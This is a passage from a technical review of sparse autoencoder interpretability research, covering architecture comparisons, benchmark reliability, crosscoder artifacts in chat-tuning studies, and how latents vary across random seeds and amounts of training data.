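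With 135 ratings per architecture, however, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points would be hard to tell from chance. A larger automated test covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries. Google's Gemini Flash described each latent and then predicted its activations from the description. Average scores differed slightly between architectures, but scores varied far more between latents of the same architecture.

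The clearest difference was that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated dictionaries did. JumpReLU had no more of these than TopK. Such latents tend to rank highest by mean activation, so a Gated dictionary might give a different top ten on the same texts, even if its typical latent is no easier to interpret.

### Rankings that change with the task

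*SAEBench* extended this kind of comparison to seven architectures and eight measures. It trained over 200 dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. For each model, all the dictionaries were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0s from 20 to about 1,000.

These are the main results for the widest Gemma dictionaries:

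| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK best, then TopK and JumpReLU; ReLU worst |
| The same, L0 of 100 to 500 | most architectures about equal; ReLU and P-annealing (a ReLU variant) worse |
| Separating related concepts, L0 of 40 to 200 | Matryoshka best |
| Classifying text with one latent | Matryoshka best at an L0 of 40 to 200, but ReLU best overall, at an L0 above 200 |

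Classifying text with one latent is closest to a search for differentially active latents. For each of 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a profession or a programming language, the researchers averaged each latent's activation over the text, picked the latent whose mean differed most between the two classes, and measured how well it classified new texts. ReLU, the worst architecture for reconstruction, gave the best result, although all the scores fell within a narrow range.

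The benchmark's task for removing dangerous biology knowledge selects latents by firing rate. It discards those that fire too often on Wikipedia text, keeps those that fire most often on biology text, and forces the selected latents to negative values whenever they activate. ReLU autoencoders did about as well on this task as the newer architectures.

Several tests measure how well an SAE separates related concepts. In one, the researchers edit latents to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. In another, they take a classifier that has confused profession with gender and remove the latents for gender. Matryoshka SAEs did best on the second test in Gemma 2 2B but had no such advantage in Pythia-160M, so the better architecture may depend on the language model.

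### How far to trust these rankings

Chanin audited six of the benchmark's measures and found two unreliable. One is spurious correlation removal, the gender-removal test. The other is targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores on both measures fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better.

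Chanin found a further problem using artificial data with known features. The spurious correlation test ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of ten latents. Matryoshka SAEs had led on five of the eight measures in *SAEBench*, including the two in question. Their lead on the other three (absorption, one-latent classification and the Paris test) does not depend on those two.

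Chanin also ran each measure five times on one canonical Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the spread, he worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-latent classification, original five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| One-latent classification, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
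| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The version with 113 datasets, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, was the most reliable measure in the audit. It clearly separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka dictionaries throughout training, but it separated variants of the same architecture poorly. A small lead on the original version is weak evidence for choosing one architecture over another.

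Neither *SAEBench* nor Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the ranked lists that different architectures produce for the same pair of conditions. A crosscoder study comes closer, because it changed only the sparsity method and examined which latents then appeared to differ between two models.

### Concepts that look new in the chat model

The crosscoders in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* are a different tool from the SAEs in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Each SAE in those suites learns from one language model, whereas these crosscoders learn from a base model and its chat version together. Every latent has one activation $f_j$, computed from both models, but a separate decoder direction for each:

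$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent's base direction has almost no length, it seems to matter only in the chat model. The usual score for this is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right)$$

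A latent with equal lengths scores 0.5, and one with a score of at least 0.9 counts as chat-only.

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j f_j (\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$, which can make a shared concept look chat-only in two ways.

Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model and 0.3 to the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. With an activation of 1, the penalty shortens both directions by $\lambda/2$, to 0.7 and 0. This shrinkage makes the score 1, although the base model has the concept too. Without the penalty, the score would be 0.85.

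**Decoupling.** Suppose instead that a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with a separate latent for each model. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ either way, so it does not favour the shared latent. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it limits the number of active latents, and the shared latent counts as one towards that limit while the separate latents count as two.

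To see how often this happens, the researchers trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, both with an L0 of 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents. For each one, they measured how much of its chat direction was also present in the base model's activations, either in the reconstruction or in the error. Most were not specific to the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer latents chat-only, but most of those did prove specific to the chat model.

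The researchers then tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the real chat model's over nine tokens near the start of each response.

The researchers took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder (the chat-only ones for L1 and the highest-scoring ones for BatchTopK) and split them in half by score. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. With L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half. Using all of a crosscoder's latents closed 78% of the gap with either method. The sparsity method therefore barely changed how much of the difference between the models the dictionary captured, but it changed which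 latents appeared responsible.

Ranking the L1 latents by the presence test instead of by direction length recovered most of the lost performance, so an extra check can partly make up for a poor choice of architecture. The researchers saw similar effects of the L1 penalty in Llama 3 models, but they studied only small models at middle layers. They also could not tell a newly learned concept from an old one that now fires in different situations.

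Neither suite uses an L1 penalty or gives a latent two directions, so these errors do not carry over directly. Another finding is that about 40% of the chat-only BatchTopK latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at those markers alone brought its predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did. A search comparing a base model with its chat version could therefore miss much of what chat tuning changed if it discards every marker or uses a dictionary trained without them.

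## Retraining the same dictionary

An SAE's initial weights are random and depend on a seed. Changing only the seed and retraining produces a dictionary with partly different latents. Differences between dictionaries are therefore evidence for an effect of width, L0 or architecture only if they are larger than the differences caused by changing the seed.

### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

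They paired the latents one to one, much as Balagansky and colleagues did across layers, but did it twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents qualified. With nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

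The overlap depended on the settings:

| Change | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|
| More latents | lower |
| Higher $K$ | lower |
| Longer training | higher |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK | higher, even at similar sparsity |

The lowest figure was 30%, for TopK dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3.1 8B. This is the closest published evidence on Llama Scope's wide MLP dictionaries, which were trained on the same language model and site and have about the same width. The 2026 conference version suggests that TopK depends more on the seed because it is discontinuous, which may increase the number of different solutions training can reach.

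A latent found in only one run can still be easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other run fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. In a comparison of legal and ordinary text, the citation latent could rank near the top with one seed and have no equivalent with the other.

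Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the matches Balagansky and colleagues found across layers probably depend on this shared seed. It may also affect a search repeated at several L0s, because dictionaries of the same width may have started from the same weights. A latent that appears at every L0 might still disappear with a new seed, and the original suite has no second seed to test this.

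### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big\}$$

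A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The average reappearance rate was about 75%. This is well above 42%, but it was measured on a narrower dictionary at a different site, with a test that ignores encoder directions.

They also compared several kinds of SAE at the same layer and width:

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
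|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible but reconstructed the activations least accurately. JumpReLU SAEs did better than TopK SAEs, which is encouraging for Gemma Scope. However, Gerasimov and colleagues say their JumpReLU SAEs use an L1-style penalty, whereas Gemma Scope penalises the number of active latents.

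Raising $K$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable TopK latents from 62% to 50%, but raising L0 from 29 to 93 barely changed the share for JumpReLU. The higher L0s that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend may therefore make TopK dictionaries less reproducible. The TopK result fits the earlier suggestion that spare active latents allow many different dictionaries to reconstruct equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, 56% of latents were stable and 1% were unstable in dictionaries with 16,384 latents. In dictionaries with 65,536 latents, 48% were stable and 2% were unstable. Few latents were unique to one run, but only about half appeared in nearly all runs. Wider dictionaries were not always less stable. At layer 4 of GPT-2, for example, they had a smaller share of unstable latents.

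In the main GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Unstable latents tended to track spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often tracked phrases or grammatical roles, such as reflexive pronouns. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. These are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable latent could still account for much of the difference between two particular conditions.

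Low stability can also reveal that a model has no learned features for a dictionary to find. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable latents, although some automatic descriptions still scored highly.

### The same space, divided differently

A latent may fail to reappear because the new dictionary either lacks its information or divides the same information among different latents. As a simple example of the second case, suppose one run places three latents in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another places them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reconstruct any vector in the plane with at most two active latents, but no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any in the other set.

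Now suppose that texts in condition A contain a vector of length 1 at 60° and texts in condition B contain nothing in this plane:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that differ | those at 0° and 120°, by 1 each | the one at 60°, by 1 |
| Latents with a counterpart in the other run | none | none |
| Total difference | length 1 at 60° | length 1 at 60° |

A researcher who compared the two lists latent by latent would conclude that nothing had replicated, although both runs found exactly the same difference.

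Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. They took the $r$ main directions of the unstable latents in run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable latents in run $s$ lay in the space that these directions span:

$$\text{overlap}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_r^{(a)} X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)} \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $X^{(s)}$ contains the unstable latents' decoder directions, and $P_r^{(a)}$ projects them onto that space. One run's directions captured another run's unstable latents almost as well as that run's own main directions did.

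These spaces are large, however. The unstable latents effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable ones. A random 450-dimensional space would capture 59% of a random direction's squared length, so a high overlap is weak evidence about any single latent.

An experiment with artificial data shows the mechanism is possible. It used 80 features with general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to one plane. Training runs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a language model arises this way.

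For comparisons between conditions, it makes sense to report a direction as well as a list of latents. If $T$ is the set of top-ranked latents and $m_i$ is the difference in mean activation, the direction is

$$\Delta_T = \sum_{i \in T} m_i\, d_i$$

The set should contain only the top latents, because summing over the whole dictionary gives the difference between the average reconstructions. That difference will be about the same for any two accurate dictionaries, whatever their latents are.

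A latent's number is no help in this comparison, because it identifies the latent only within one checkpoint.

### More training data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same two-way matching as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B.

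| Training activations | BatchTopK: same counterpart in both pairings | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same counterpart in both pairings | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, and scores on the *SAEBench* tasks often were as well. The scores that varied more did not consistently improve with more data. A dictionary can therefore look fully trained on the usual measures while most of its latents are still far from their final directions.

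A theorem in the paper helps explain the gap. Under several conditions, dictionaries trained on less and more data will approach the same latents. Two of these conditions are that only one set of latents minimises the loss (ignoring their order) and that training finds it. Reconstruction can be good even if neither condition holds, because many dictionaries can have almost the same loss, as in the plane example. The directions can therefore keep changing once the loss is low, with little further gain in reconstruction. The finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction fits this account, since the loss then barely constrains their directions.

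The shared percentages probably overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latents have the same number in both dictionaries. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of latents, so the runs probably started from the same weights. That could also explain why the two pairings often agree on a counterpart even when the directions are not very similar. Latent 2782, for instance, responded to the word "average" and statistical expressions after 5 million activations, but to mathematical formatting after 500 million.

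Some seed dependence remains even with more training data. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%. Llama Scope's dictionaries use TopK and were trained on far fewer tokens than Gemma Scope's, so their latents probably depend more on the seed. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two suites also use different language models.

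### Seed effects and design effects

Chanin measured how much of the variation in benchmark scores comes from the SAE's design. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them at nine points during training. For spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation with ten latents, the choice of variant explained only 9% and 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the seed and the point in training. A comparison based on one run per variant could easily have ranked the variants in the wrong order.

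The choice of seed can also add more uncertainty than the choice of documents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* trained five small TopK dictionaries on a tiny language model and estimated the standard error of one measure of reproducibility. The choice of seed contributed 0.0038 and the choice of documents 0.0018, so error bars that covered only the documents would have been much too narrow.

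### A check with the seeds in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues released extra seeds for the dictionaries at the four selected depths, but only for one combination of width and L0. A researcher could use them as follows:

1. Find the combination with several seeds in a four-depth folder, such as "resid_post".
2. Record the language model's activations for both conditions once, then encode the same tokens with every seed.
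3. Remove latents that never fire. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also removes latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less.
4. Rank the latents in each dictionary by the same measure and keep the top 100.
5. For each of these latents, find the closest decoder direction in the other dictionaries. Accept it as a counterpart if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 and the two latents fire on the same tokens.
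6. Count how many of the top 100 have a counterpart in the other dictionary's top 100.
7. For latents without one, measure how much of their direction lies in the space spanned by the other top 100. Compare this with the space spanned by 100 random latents from the same dictionary.

The second condition in step 5 guards against accepting a neighbouring direction by mistake. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on Pythia-70M in which the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

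The researcher can then repeat steps 4 to 6 with a different design. These results are invented:

| What changes | Top-100 latents with a counterpart in the other top 100 |
|---|---|
| Half of the texts replaced | 80 |
| Seed | 55 |
| L0 | 52 |
| Width | 30 |

Here, changing L0 has about the same effect as changing the seed, so there is little evidence that L0 matters. Changing the width has a clearly larger effect. It is best to compare the dictionary trained with the new design to the dictionaries from every available seed. If one of them matches it much better than the others do, the two may have started from the same weights, and comparing that pair would understate the effect of the design.

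As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this check with the Gemma Scope 2 seeds. Results from such a study would apply most directly to the one combination of width and L0 that has these seeds, since reproducibility varies with both width and L0.

A researcher can estimate stability from a single dictionary, without training extra seeds. Lim and colleagues predicted which latents would reappear from six simple statistics, with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for firing rate alone. The best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.82, was a latent's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents with higher similarity were more likely to reappear. This similarity would be easy to compute for Llama Scope because it needs only the decoder weights, but Lim and colleagues tested only TopK dictionaries on much smaller models.

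A latent that reappears with every seed may still mix several concepts, because dictionaries trained from different seeds could all learn the mixtures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found at low L0. The similar decoder directions they treat as a warning sign also resemble the crowding that predicts stability.
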